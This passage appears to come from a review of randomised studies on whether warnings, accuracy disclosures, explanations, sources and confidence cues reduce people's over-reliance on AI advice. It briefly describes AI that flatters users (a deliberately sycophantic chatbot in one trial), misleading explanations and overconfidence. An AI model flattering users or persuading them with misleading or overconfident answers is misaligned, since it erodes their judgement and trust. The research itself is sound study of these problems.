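*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used a task in which anyone could check the AI by looking at the picture. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined whether the patient was ill. After some practice, participants classified 60 samples with an AI's "positive" or "negative" label above each one, then 25 more without the AI. The AI mislabelled ten of the 60 samples, and those ten all had the same 60-to-40 mix of colours.

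Before the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and others read neither statement. In the second and third experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment also had a group that read the warning but never received the AI's help. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

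| | People | With the AI's wrong label | Later, without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| First experiment: "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| First experiment: no information | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| Second experiment: general warning | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| Second experiment: no warning | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| Third experiment: general warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
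| Third experiment: no warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| Third experiment: never had the AI | 78 | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that it is better to tell people how often an AI is wrong than how often it is right. The averages fit that conclusion, but the evidence is weak. Only the group that read "20% wrong" and the group that read nothing clearly differed from each other, and only in the second half of the samples with AI help. The gap between 13% and 20% could be due to chance.

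This removes most of the apparent conflict with Kim and Song, who compared the same two wordings in a desert survival task. Vicente and Matute report that Kim and Song found people accepted fewer of the AI's recommendations after reading either figure than after reading none, and that the wording made no difference. An older experiment by Lacson and colleagues did find a difference between "80% correct" and "20% incorrect" when people searched for a letter among other letters. It is therefore still unclear whether the wording matters.

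People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy do not explain the results either. Participants who read "80% correct" later estimated that the AI had been wrong 35% of the time, while those who read "20% wrong" estimated 27%. The first group thought worse of the AI but, if anything, copied more of its errors. Participants who read neither figure came closest to the true error rate of about 17%, with an estimate of 22%, but copied the most errors.

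The second experiment is the best evidence that a general warning can help people tell wrong outputs from right ones. Warned participants copied far fewer of the AI's errors without rejecting more of its good advice. On samples with the opposite mix of colours, where the AI was right, both groups made errors about 6% of the time. The error rates on the two kinds of sample give a sensitivity of about 2.5 with the warning and 2.1 without it. Warned participants were also somewhat more cautious, with a response criterion of −0.3 compared with −0.5.

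In the third experiment, however, the same warning had no clear effect while the AI was on. Warned participants misclassified 32% of the samples that the AI had mislabelled, although people working alone misclassified only 4%. Most participants knew that the AI made mistakes, since 85% of the warned group and 81% of the unwarned group said afterwards that they had noticed some. (The AI's help did have a benefit: on the opposite mix, it reduced errors from 13% to between 3% and 5%.)

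Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still reduced the bias that persisted after the AI was removed. In the final samples, unwarned participants made clearly more errors than people who had never had the AI, while warned participants did not. This argument is weak because the warned and unwarned groups did not clearly differ.

The second and third experiments used the same warning and almost the same procedure, so combining them gives a better estimate. When the more precise result is given more weight, the combined estimate is that the warning reduced copied errors by about nine percentage points while the AI was on (95% interval roughly one to 16) and later errors by about 12 points (roughly five to 18). The warning probably helps in this task, but it leaves most of the AI's influence in place. It also had no clear effect on how people classified new samples with equal numbers of dark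 and light cells, which they tended to judge as the AI would have.

### A disclaimer, highlighted words and an implied answer

Bo and colleagues compared a disclaimer with two other remedies. Their 400 participants each answered two logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the contents of two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was good or bad. One group saw only the advice. A second group saw every answer with a fixed disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".

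For a third group, the researchers highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability, using red for those below about 37% and pink for those between about 37% and 61%. The fourth group read the model's reasoning without its conclusion. On the logic questions, the advice supported an option without naming it, and on the jars, it stopped before the final calculation.

The table covers only cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the advice. Advice counts as "helpful" if it would have improved that answer and "unhelpful" otherwise. For the jars, participants count as following the advice if they moved their answer more than halfway towards it.

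| | Advice only | Disclaimer | Highlighted words | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: followed helpful advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Logic: followed unhelpful advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Logic: sensitivity (d′) | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Logic: response criterion (c) | −0.28 | −0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Jars: followed helpful advice | 80% | 74% | 80% | 45% |
| Jars: followed unhelpful advice | 61% | 53% | 58% | 45% |
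| Jars: sensitivity (d′) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Jars: response criterion (c) | −0.56 | −0.36 | −0.52 | 0.13 |

On the logic questions, the disclaimer seems to have led participants to follow less of the unhelpful advice without following less of the helpful advice. It was the only remedy that clearly improved appropriate reliance, which Bo and colleagues measure as the ratio of helpful to unhelpful advice followed. That ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62. Participants who saw the disclaimer also gained less confidence when they followed unhelpful advice than when they followed helpful advice.

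There are reasons to doubt this result. Its p-value was 0.04, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran. With three remedies and two tasks, the chance of at least one such result would be roughly one in four even if no remedy worked. The disclaimer also did not clearly raise the share of questions that participants finally got right, and it is hard to see how it could have worked. It was the same for good and bad advice, so it could help people tell them apart only by making them examine the reasoning. Yet participants who saw it spent about as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as those who did not.

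In the jar estimation task, the disclaimer only made people more cautious. They followed less of the advice, whether it was helpful or not, and their ability to tell helpful advice from unhelpful advice did not change. This makes sense, because the photographs hid many of the beans and nobody could verify an estimate however carefully they looked.

The highlighting also mainly made people more cautious on the logic questions. The probabilities behind it may have been of little use to them, because a model can give a low probability to a word in a correct sentence when a synonym would fit as well, or a high probability to every word of a false sentence. Participants did not know how the researchers had chosen the colours, but they rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice. Their confidence also rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the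 highlighted advice than after right ones.

Withholding the conclusion is a form of cognitive forcing. In both tasks, it made people rely more on themselves when the advice was bad, but it also made them less likely to follow good advice. In the jar task, 67% moved their estimate at least slightly towards helpful advice, compared with 91% of those who saw the finished estimate. They had to do the last calculation themselves to learn what the AI recommended, and many apparently decided it was not worth the effort. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, those who read the advice in this form spent nearly twice as long on it as those who saw the number.

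### Disclosing how often an adviser is right

Users who see a general warning do not learn from it how often the AI is wrong. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested the effect of giving people that information. They used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person and two were lying. The 545 participants read five transcripts, guessed who was telling the truth in each, and then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right about one, two or three of the five transcripts, and about half of the participants learned how many.

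| The AI was right about | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in participants' accuracy, hidden | Change in participants' accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22% | 14% | −5 points | 0 points |
| 2 of 5 | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 3 of 5 | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

Participants who were not told the AI's accuracy switched about equally often whatever its quality. They expected it to be right about three times in five, so disclosure changed their behaviour only when the AI was less accurate than that. Disclosure most helped participants with the worst AI, who lost five percentage points of accuracy when they were not told its quality and none when they were. The two-point gains and losses with the middling AI could be due to chance.

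Disclosure gave participants a reason to change how readily they accepted advice (their response criterion), but did not help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice (their sensitivity). Such a change is valuable when the adviser is less accurate than its users, but less so when it is usually right.

Telling participants the AI's accuracy also did not correct their overconfidence in their own guesses. Participants with the most accurate AI judged 37% of the transcripts correctly on their own, while the AI judged 60% correctly. They would have done best by adopting all its guesses, but even those who knew its accuracy got only 46% right. On average, they were about 60% confident in their own guesses, so the AI seemed to them no more accurate than they were.

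In one respect this disclosure was better than any a real product could offer, because it gave the AI's accuracy on the same five transcripts the participant saw. A company can usually report only how its system performed on other questions, which may be easier or harder than the user's.

### Pointing to a particular weakness

A more specific warning tells users which kind of case the AI tends to get wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave 225 people one of three tasks, either spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, some with an AI, and some with an AI and notes about its weaknesses. The simulated AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but only three of ten from two difficult groups, such as very short reviews or two similar kinds of woodpecker. The notes appeared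 only on these ten items and said, for example, that the model was 20% accurate on this type of item.

People with the AI and the notes did better than people working alone on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite images. Whether the notes helped depends on the comparison with people who had the AI without them, and the notes did not clearly improve overall performance in any of the three tasks. They clearly helped with only one of the six groups of difficult items, the woodpeckers. Participants who saw only the AI's answer did worse on these birds than people working alone, but participants who also had the notes did not.

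The three tasks show that a specific warning works only if people have room to improve and can find the right answer themselves. People could tell the woodpeckers apart once they knew the AI mixed them up. The satellite images left little room for improvement, because people working alone already labelled about 90% of them correctly. With the reviews, people doubted the AI's answer but had no good way to find the right one, since those working alone were right only 56% of the time.

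Even so, they could have used the notes on the reviews without any skill at spotting fakes. A review is either genuine or fake, so if an AI is wrong four times in five, the opposite of its answer is usually right. Reversing the AI's answer whenever a note appeared would have given the right answer on seven of the ten difficult reviews. Yet the notes made no clear difference to accuracy on these reviews. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement, but participants clearly did not all learn to reverse the answers. They may have needed practice, since those with notes became more accurate as they worked through the reviews and the birds.

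Warning users about a specific weakness may also change their opinion of a system more than their behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a trial in which 2,610 people discussed a real dilemma from their own lives with a chatbot designed to be sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with users and flatter them. The trial compared three banners that stayed above the chat throughout. The first disclosed only that the participant was talking to an AI, and it made no measurable difference to what people thought of the chatbot. The second disclosed that the chatbot was sycophantic, and the third also described the effects of sycophancy.

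The two explicit banners made people see the chatbot as less objective, and the third banner slightly lowered their rating of its answers, by 0.14 standard deviations. But participants felt just as understood and cared for, and the banners had limited effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced them. Someone in a dispute with a friend can't look up whether the advice is right, and even if they know the chatbot flatters its users, they can't easily work out what it would have advised without the flattery.

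The most specific warnings tell people that the text they have just read is wrong. In their second experiment, with 620 people, Spearing and colleagues followed a new article about trickle-down economics with a 77-word note, which stated that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The note reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations. A general warning before the article reduced it by 0.25, which could be due to chance, and the two effects did not clearly differ. Only people who received both the warning and the note ended up with views statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never read the misleading arguments.

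This note gave readers the result of a fact-check, which spared them part of the work of evaluating the article. It also gave arguments against the theory, which might have changed some people's minds even without the misleading article. Writing such a note requires someone to check the facts first, which is rarely possible for an answer a chatbot has just written for one user.

### Why the results differ

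Blanchard and colleagues conclude in their review that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they examined, and that warnings about where an AI tends to fail look more promising. Their conclusion about general warnings is reasonable but rests on few trials. Only three of the 18 studies in the review's main table tested a general warning: Kıyak and colleagues, Spearing and colleagues, and Bo and colleagues. The review does not cover Vicente and Matute's experiments, whose results are more favourable to general warnings.

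The second half is less well supported. Blanchard and colleagues write that Cabrera and colleagues' notes improved error detection and appropriate reliance in all three tasks. This overstates the result, because the notes had a clear benefit in only one of six groups of difficult items. Bo and colleagues compared a general warning with cues that marked particular words, and the general warning did better on the logic questions. Specific cues can help only if they usually mark real errors, and cues based on word probabilities may not.

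The next table sets out the trials of general warnings for which acceptance rates are available.

| | Could people check the advice on the spot? | Followed it without a warning | Followed it with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kıyak and colleagues: ambiguous diagnoses | No | 15% | 16% |
| Vicente and Matute: tissue samples, second experiment | Yes, by looking | 30% | 17% |
| Vicente and Matute: tissue samples, third experiment | Yes, by looking | 35% | 32% |
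| Bo and colleagues: unhelpful advice on logic | Yes, by reasoning | 56% | 44% |
| Bo and colleagues: unhelpful advice on jars | Hardly | 61% | 53% |

Some of the spread in results is probably due to chance. The warning in the second tissue experiment reduced copied errors by about 40%. A reduction of that size would have lowered the medical students' switching rate to about 9%, which is consistent with Kıyak and colleagues' data. Their trial was too small to show whether its warning had a similar effect, so it does not contradict the more favourable trials.

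Ease of checking probably explains part of the remaining differences between results, since a warning to check is useful only to people who can. The only signs that a general warning improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad come from the tissue samples and the logic questions, where everything they needed was on the screen. With the jars, people became more cautious but no better at telling good advice from bad. With the economics article, even a long warning produced distrust without clearly changing people's views.

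But a warning can fail even when people are able to check the output. The warning in the third tissue experiment had little effect, although participants could see the answer for themselves, and neither did the word "Verify" in Skitka's cockpit simulator have much effect. Skitka's students had to attend to a joystick at the same time. The participants in the tissue experiment had no second task, but they had to judge 60 similar pictures in a row, and the AI was right about most of them.

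Repetition may also have helped the warning work in the tissue task, because the AI's errors followed a pattern and someone who caught one could recognise the other nine. In the first tissue experiment, people given no information about the AI's accuracy copied more errors as they went on, while those who had read "20% wrong" copied them at about the same rate throughout. The warning may have kept people from becoming complacent more than it made them sceptical. The medical students saw only three pieces of advice and Bo and colleagues' participants only four, too few to learn a pattern or grow complacent.

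The warnings also differed in wording and placement, but in too many ways at once to tell which differences mattered. Vicente and Matute showed theirs once, on a separate screen before the task. Bo and colleagues attached theirs to each answer, and Spearing and colleagues put the disclaimer after the article, when people had already read its arguments. The sentence that failed twice is the one ChatGPT displays, so many participants may have seen it too often to notice it, whereas the other warnings were new to them.

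That possibility matters for warnings users see every day. The experiments by Vicente and Matute, Bo and colleagues, and Spearing and colleagues typically took 15 minutes or less. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to work best on new or occasional users, and suggest varying its wording or showing it only when errors are especially likely.

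## Randomised tests of explanations, sources and confidence cues

Explanations, sources and confidence cues vary from answer to answer, unlike a general warning, so each could in principle help people reject wrong answers and accept right ones.

An explanation can also help users notice that an answer is wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked people whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Some participants saw an AI answer of "yes", followed by a paragraph that put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about half, which exposes the error, but the figures make the answer look well researched to anyone who doesn't do the division.

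"Explanation" has two meanings in this research. In older work it usually means an account of how a system reached its output, such as which features of a loan application counted most. A chatbot's explanation usually consists of details supporting its answer, and may not describe how the model reached that answer. Kim and colleagues had 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Many, especially those who knew little about language models, took its explanations as fairly faithful accounts of how it worked.

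### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice. Kim and colleagues list several possible reasons: people may judge explanations by their fluency instead of reading them closely, trust a system more simply because it offers reasons, or know too little to spot a bad explanation.

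*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) reduced over-reliance with cognitive forcing, which makes people think before accepting an AI's answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) found that explanations also reduce over-reliance when they make the AI's answer easier to check.

The idea behind this last finding is that people weigh the effort of a check against what it might save them. In a simple version, a check is worthwhile when:

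p × g × L > c

Here p is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, g is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and c is the time or effort the check takes. Suppose a wrong answer would take 60 minutes to put right, the user thinks there is a 10% chance of one, and a check would catch it 80% of the time. By the user's estimate, checking would then save 4.8 minutes on average. If the check takes ten minutes, the user has good reason to skip it. If an explanation cuts that to two minutes, the check becomes worthwhile.

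But a fluent explanation may also make the user think an error is less likely. If p falls from 10% to 3%, the check is worth only 1.4 minutes, and the user skips it even though it now takes less time. Whether an explanation reduces over-reliance therefore depends on which effect is larger. Few people do this arithmetic, but the formula helps to explain why so many explanations fail. The Brazil explanation lets the user check the answer with one division, whereas most explanations support a claim the user can't verify by adding several more unverifiable claims.

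### Explanations and sources on factual questions

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults, recruited online, eight yes-or-no questions each, with answers from an invented AI system called Theta. The questions came from children's books of surprising facts, and the researchers kept only those that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers stood alone, some had an explanation written by ChatGPT, some had links to three sources, and some had both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web, and they never learned which answers were right.

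| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Response criterion (c) | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.55 | −0.79 |

Two of the sensitivities are negative because participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. They did so because the right answer was usually the less plausible option in the questions chosen. For the same reason, the acceptance rates for wrong answers include many people who would have chosen the same answer without Theta.

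Across answers with and without sources, explanations raised participants' acceptance of wrong answers from 73.2% to 79.9% and of right answers from 70.3% to 79.1%. For wrong answers without sources, the increase from 78.2% to 82.8% could be due to chance. Participants could not tell good explanations from bad ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated the justification for right answers 5.52 and for wrong answers 5.51.

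Sources, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, while participants' general readiness to accept answers hardly changed. Sources are one of the few remedies that helped people tell wrong outputs from right ones, although people remained poor at it.

Participants opened sources for about a quarter of the answers that had them, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't and 19.5% for answers that had no links. Participants chose whether to click, so the gap between the first two figures may partly reflect that more careful people opened sources. Even those who opened a source accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Users who follow a link still have to find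 the relevant fact on the page.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, as the Brazil one did. Participants accepted 69.7% of the answers with these explanations, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. Kim and colleagues also write that contradictory explanations led to less over-reliance than no explanation, but the difference between 69.7% and 73.2% could easily be due to chance. The contradictions seem to have cancelled the explanations' persuasive effect without making people more sceptical than they would have been of an answer alone. The contradictions also arose by accident, and the three questions they affected may have differed from the others in other ways.

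Part of the effect of sources may come from the contrast between answers with links and answers without. Each participant saw both kinds, and 29 wrote that they had departed from Theta's answer when it gave no sources. Someone whose chatbot always supplies links could not use missing links as a clue. Fake or irrelevant sources might even make wrong answers more convincing.

The best format depends on how often the system is right. In this experiment, where Theta was right half the time, participants answered 52.6% of questions correctly with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If they behaved the same way with a more accurate system, adding the explanation would improve their results once the system was right more than about 57% of the time. With a system that was right 90% of the time, they would answer 74% of questions correctly with both and 69% with sources alone,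 but with the explanation they would also accept more of the system's errors. A company that measures only how often its users answer correctly would therefore have reason to include explanations that increase over-reliance.

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested a more precise way to support individual claims than linking to whole documents. Their interface, also called PaperTrail, split a language model's answers into separate claims, matched these to evidence in scientific papers, and showed which claims had no support and which findings the answers had left out. Twenty-six researchers questioned the model about the papers and then edited text it had written. They trusted the model less after using PaperTrail than after using ordinary citations, but they did not change its text measurably more.

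The amount of editing, like other measures of similarity, is only a rough guide to reliance. Still, participants said the extra information cluttered the screen, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that people kept the model's text to avoid a mentally demanding task. PaperTrail showed them where a claim lacked support, but they still had to work out what to write instead.

### Written reasoning in teaching and medicine

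In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, a question that no source can settle. Praise counted as effective if it was specific and credited effort instead of talent. Participants judged 20 pieces of praise in each of five formats. Three experts had already decided the correct labels, and GPT-4's verdicts were right 80% of the time. GPT-4 gave written reasons for some verdicts, and for others it highlighted the words it identified as meeting the standard.

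| | No AI | Verdict only | With reasoning | With highlighting | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong where the AI was wrong: tutors | 51.6% | 66.0% | 75.0% | 65.4% | 71.8% |
| Wrong where the AI was wrong: online participants | 53.6% | 75.5% | 79.7% | 79.2% | 83.9% |
| Seconds per task: tutors | 6.7 | 5.9 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.9 |
| Seconds per task: online participants | 7.2 | 6.9 | 11.9 | 12.6 | 12.1 |

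Written reasoning increased over-reliance by about six percentage points on average, while highlighting made no clear difference. These cases were hard for people even without AI (see the no-AI column). Compared with that baseline, the verdict alone caused about 18 extra mistakes per hundred wrong verdicts, and the verdict with reasoning caused about 25.

Chen and colleagues also found that reasoning reduced under-reliance, because people accepted more of the AI's verdicts, right or wrong. Neither kind of explanation clearly improved their overall accuracy. With the AI's help, tutors were right 70% to 73% of the time and online participants 74% to 77%, and both groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted every verdict.

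Highlighting may have persuaded less because it only pointed to words in the original text and left the reader to judge them. This explanation would fit the chess experiment in which a signal to pay attention avoided some of the drawbacks of naming the move. But each participant saw only four wrong verdicts in each format, too few to rule out a modest effect of highlighting. The researchers also made the first five verdicts in each format correct so that participants would not lose confidence in the AI. This probably raised over-reliance throughout.

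In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students, who had not yet begun their main hospital placements, to three groups. All the students answered 25 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. One group had no AI help, one read correct AI explanations, and one read plausible explanations that led to a wrong option.

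Solan (2026) reports in *Study*, a news account of the trial, that students without help answered 21% of the questions correctly, those with correct explanations 23%, and those with misleading explanations 9%. The two-point gain could be due to chance, but the 12-point loss could not.

The loss of 12 points understates how often students followed the misleading explanations, because accuracy was so low to start with that it could not fall much further. If the questions had five options each, blind guessing would have scored 20%. Among students shown the misleading explanations, 70% of wrong answers, or about 64% of all answers, were the option that the explanation promoted. Students without help chose the same options about 20% of the time.

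Students chose the option favoured by a misleading explanation about 64% of the time, but those who read correct explanations chose the right option only 23% of the time. If both kinds had argued equally plainly for an answer, students would probably have followed them about equally often. Perhaps the correct explanations set out the relevant medicine without pointing as clearly to one option, and the students did not know enough to work out the answer. If so, the trial compared a more persuasive text with a less persuasive one, and it does not show that false explanations are inherently more persuasive than true ones.

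Students in both explanation groups were more confident (average ratings of 1.90 and 1.92 out of 3) than those without help (1.42). Students who read correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, while those who read misleading explanations were about equally confident in both.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) reports that correct explanations helped in an experiment where 623 members of the public judged whether a photographed mole was cancerous. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, while others also saw similar images, a heat map of the important regions, or a language model's written explanation.

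Written explanations helped and harmed accuracy the most. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that they raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that all of the formats improved accuracy overall, mostly by helping people recognise harmless moles. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* adds that participants often found vague or generic reasons more convincing than specific ones. A vague reason contains little that a reader could recognise as false. Primary care doctors, tested on a harder task, resisted wrong advice much better.

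These results suggest why explanations seem to have no effect on average. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor displayed confidence significantly changed either difference.

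This finding concerns overall performance, which may not change if people accept more right answers but also more wrong ones, as roughly happened in the tutoring study. The meta-analysis also compares experiments that differ in many other ways, and most of them predate chatbots that write their own explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to whether the person or the AI is better at the task. Combining people with AI produced gains when the people were better than the AI and losses when they were worse, perhaps because people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. Explanations would presumably help these people most, since they can tell whether an explanation is sound.

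### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing interface can delay the AI's answer, show it only when the user asks, or require the user to answer first. A person who has already worked out an answer has done most of the checking, and notices at once if the AI's answer differs.

Research by Xu and colleagues supports having users form their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. Participants who saw the recommendation first deferred to it more, and even doctors did so, according to Columbia DBMI. HospiMedica reports a suggestion that interfaces should require users to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Neither account reports how much of the extra deference went to wrong recommendations, so answering first may also have made people less receptive to good advice, as happened when Bo and colleagues withheld the AI's conclusion.

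Jones and colleagues' experiments and the film questions showed that users can still accept wrong AI answers even when they answer first or have to ask for the AI's answer. Cognitive forcing is also limited because it requires users to have relevant knowledge or information to reason with.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Small differences in how a chatbot words its confidence may greatly affect how often people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's", and 96% with "I am certain it's". The gap between the least and most confident phrases is too large to be chance. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may mean little, because all the rates are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase.

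*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested expressions of doubt in AI answers on 404 people, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups saw answers with links from an AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. One group saw the answers unchanged. In the second group, half of the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in the third, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the web.

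| | AI, no doubt | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

Doubt expressed by the AI in the first person made people agree with it less often and answer more questions correctly. Impersonal doubt had weaker effects in the same direction, which could be due to chance. The two groups did not clearly differ from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't show that only first-person wording works. The groups clearly differed only in their willingness to use the system, which first-person doubt reduced.

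People in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of the answers that expressed no doubt and 70.9% of those that expressed doubt. In the first-person group, the difference was smaller (79.5% and 73.4%) and could be due to chance. First-person doubt may have made people less trusting of all the system's answers, including those that expressed no doubt. When the AI was wrong but expressed no doubt, people in the first-person group answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw doubt.

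Participants' comments fit this reading. Those who saw first-person doubt were more likely to blame the AI's limitations (20.7% compared with 7.4%), while those who saw impersonal doubt more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. A person who thinks the AI is limited has reason to doubt all of its answers, rather than only its answer to a hard question.

Kim and colleagues varied at random which answers expressed doubt, so the doubt gave no information about which ones were wrong. It mostly made people more cautious about the answers that contained it. In the first-person group, rejection of wrong answers rose from 43.6% to 52.0% and of right ones from 7.8% to 10.8%. The response criterion (higher means less willing to accept answers) rose from about −0.8 to −0.6, while sensitivity (the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones) stayed at about 1.3. In the impersonal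 group, rejection of wrong answers rose from 32.8% to 48.0% and of right ones from 5.2% to 16.9%, and sensitivity fell from about 1.2 to 0.9.

The first-person group was, however, better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw no expressions of doubt, with a sensitivity of about 1.3 instead of 0.8. This is most likely because doubt prompted some of them to look elsewhere. The group searched the web for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that didn't, and several people wrote that they searched because of the doubt. A cue that contains no information about errors can therefore still help if it prompts users to find that information elsewhere. The size of the benefit is uncertain, though, because the analysis of right and wrong answers was exploratory and the researchers had to exclude 38% of the responses they collected.

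The group without AI did best. Nearly everyone in it searched the web (93%, compared with 19% of those who saw AI answers that expressed no doubt), and they finished faster, in 1.6 minutes per question instead of 2.1. On questions the AI got wrong, they were right 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0%. Expressing doubt in the AI's answers closed only part of this gap. An AI that was right more than half the time would have compared better.

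### What a confidence cue can add

Designers want products to show uncertainty on the answers most likely to be wrong. This depends on calibration, which is how well a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated system is correct on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and marks 30 of them as doubtful. A user who can't judge the answers herself accepts the 70 unmarked ones. If the 30 doubtful answers include 15 of the errors, she accepts 65 of the 80 right answers and five of the 20 wrong ones, a sensitivity of about 1.6. If the chatbot assigns the marks at random, about six of the 30 doubtful answers will be wrong. She then accepts 56 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones, or 70% of each, and her sensitivity is zero. She behaves the same way and is equally cautious in both cases, but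 because she relies on the marks alone, her sensitivity is limited by the chatbot's ability to detect its own errors.

Users can take a confidence cue at face value only if it is calibrated, but calibration alone doesn't help them decide which answers to accept. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80% confident" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet the cue gives users no more information than a general warning that 20% of answers are wrong. To be useful, a cue must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Users can then partly correct for exaggeration. If a system shows 95% for answers that are right 70% of the time and 80% for answers that are right 40% of the time, it still ranks its answers correctly, and a user who gets feedback could learn to discount the figures.

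In 2024, Kim and colleagues reported that researchers had often found language models to be overconfident, and that a model's wording was a poor guide to whether its answer was right. Bo and colleagues based their highlighting on word probabilities, which have a similar weakness.

Even a well-calibrated cue can fail if people misunderstand it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confident". Some thought the figure meant the probability that the answer was right, some thought it meant the share of the answer that was right, and others thought it meant how closely the answer followed its source. One said that a confident chatbot must already have checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that". But an answer with an 85% chance of being right still has a 15% chance of being wrong, so this user would still have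 reason to check it.

Warren and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, then showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about caring for a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was right or wrong, and the researchers randomly varied whether it came with sources, a confidence label, a confidence percentage, sources plus confident or doubtful wording, or none of these.

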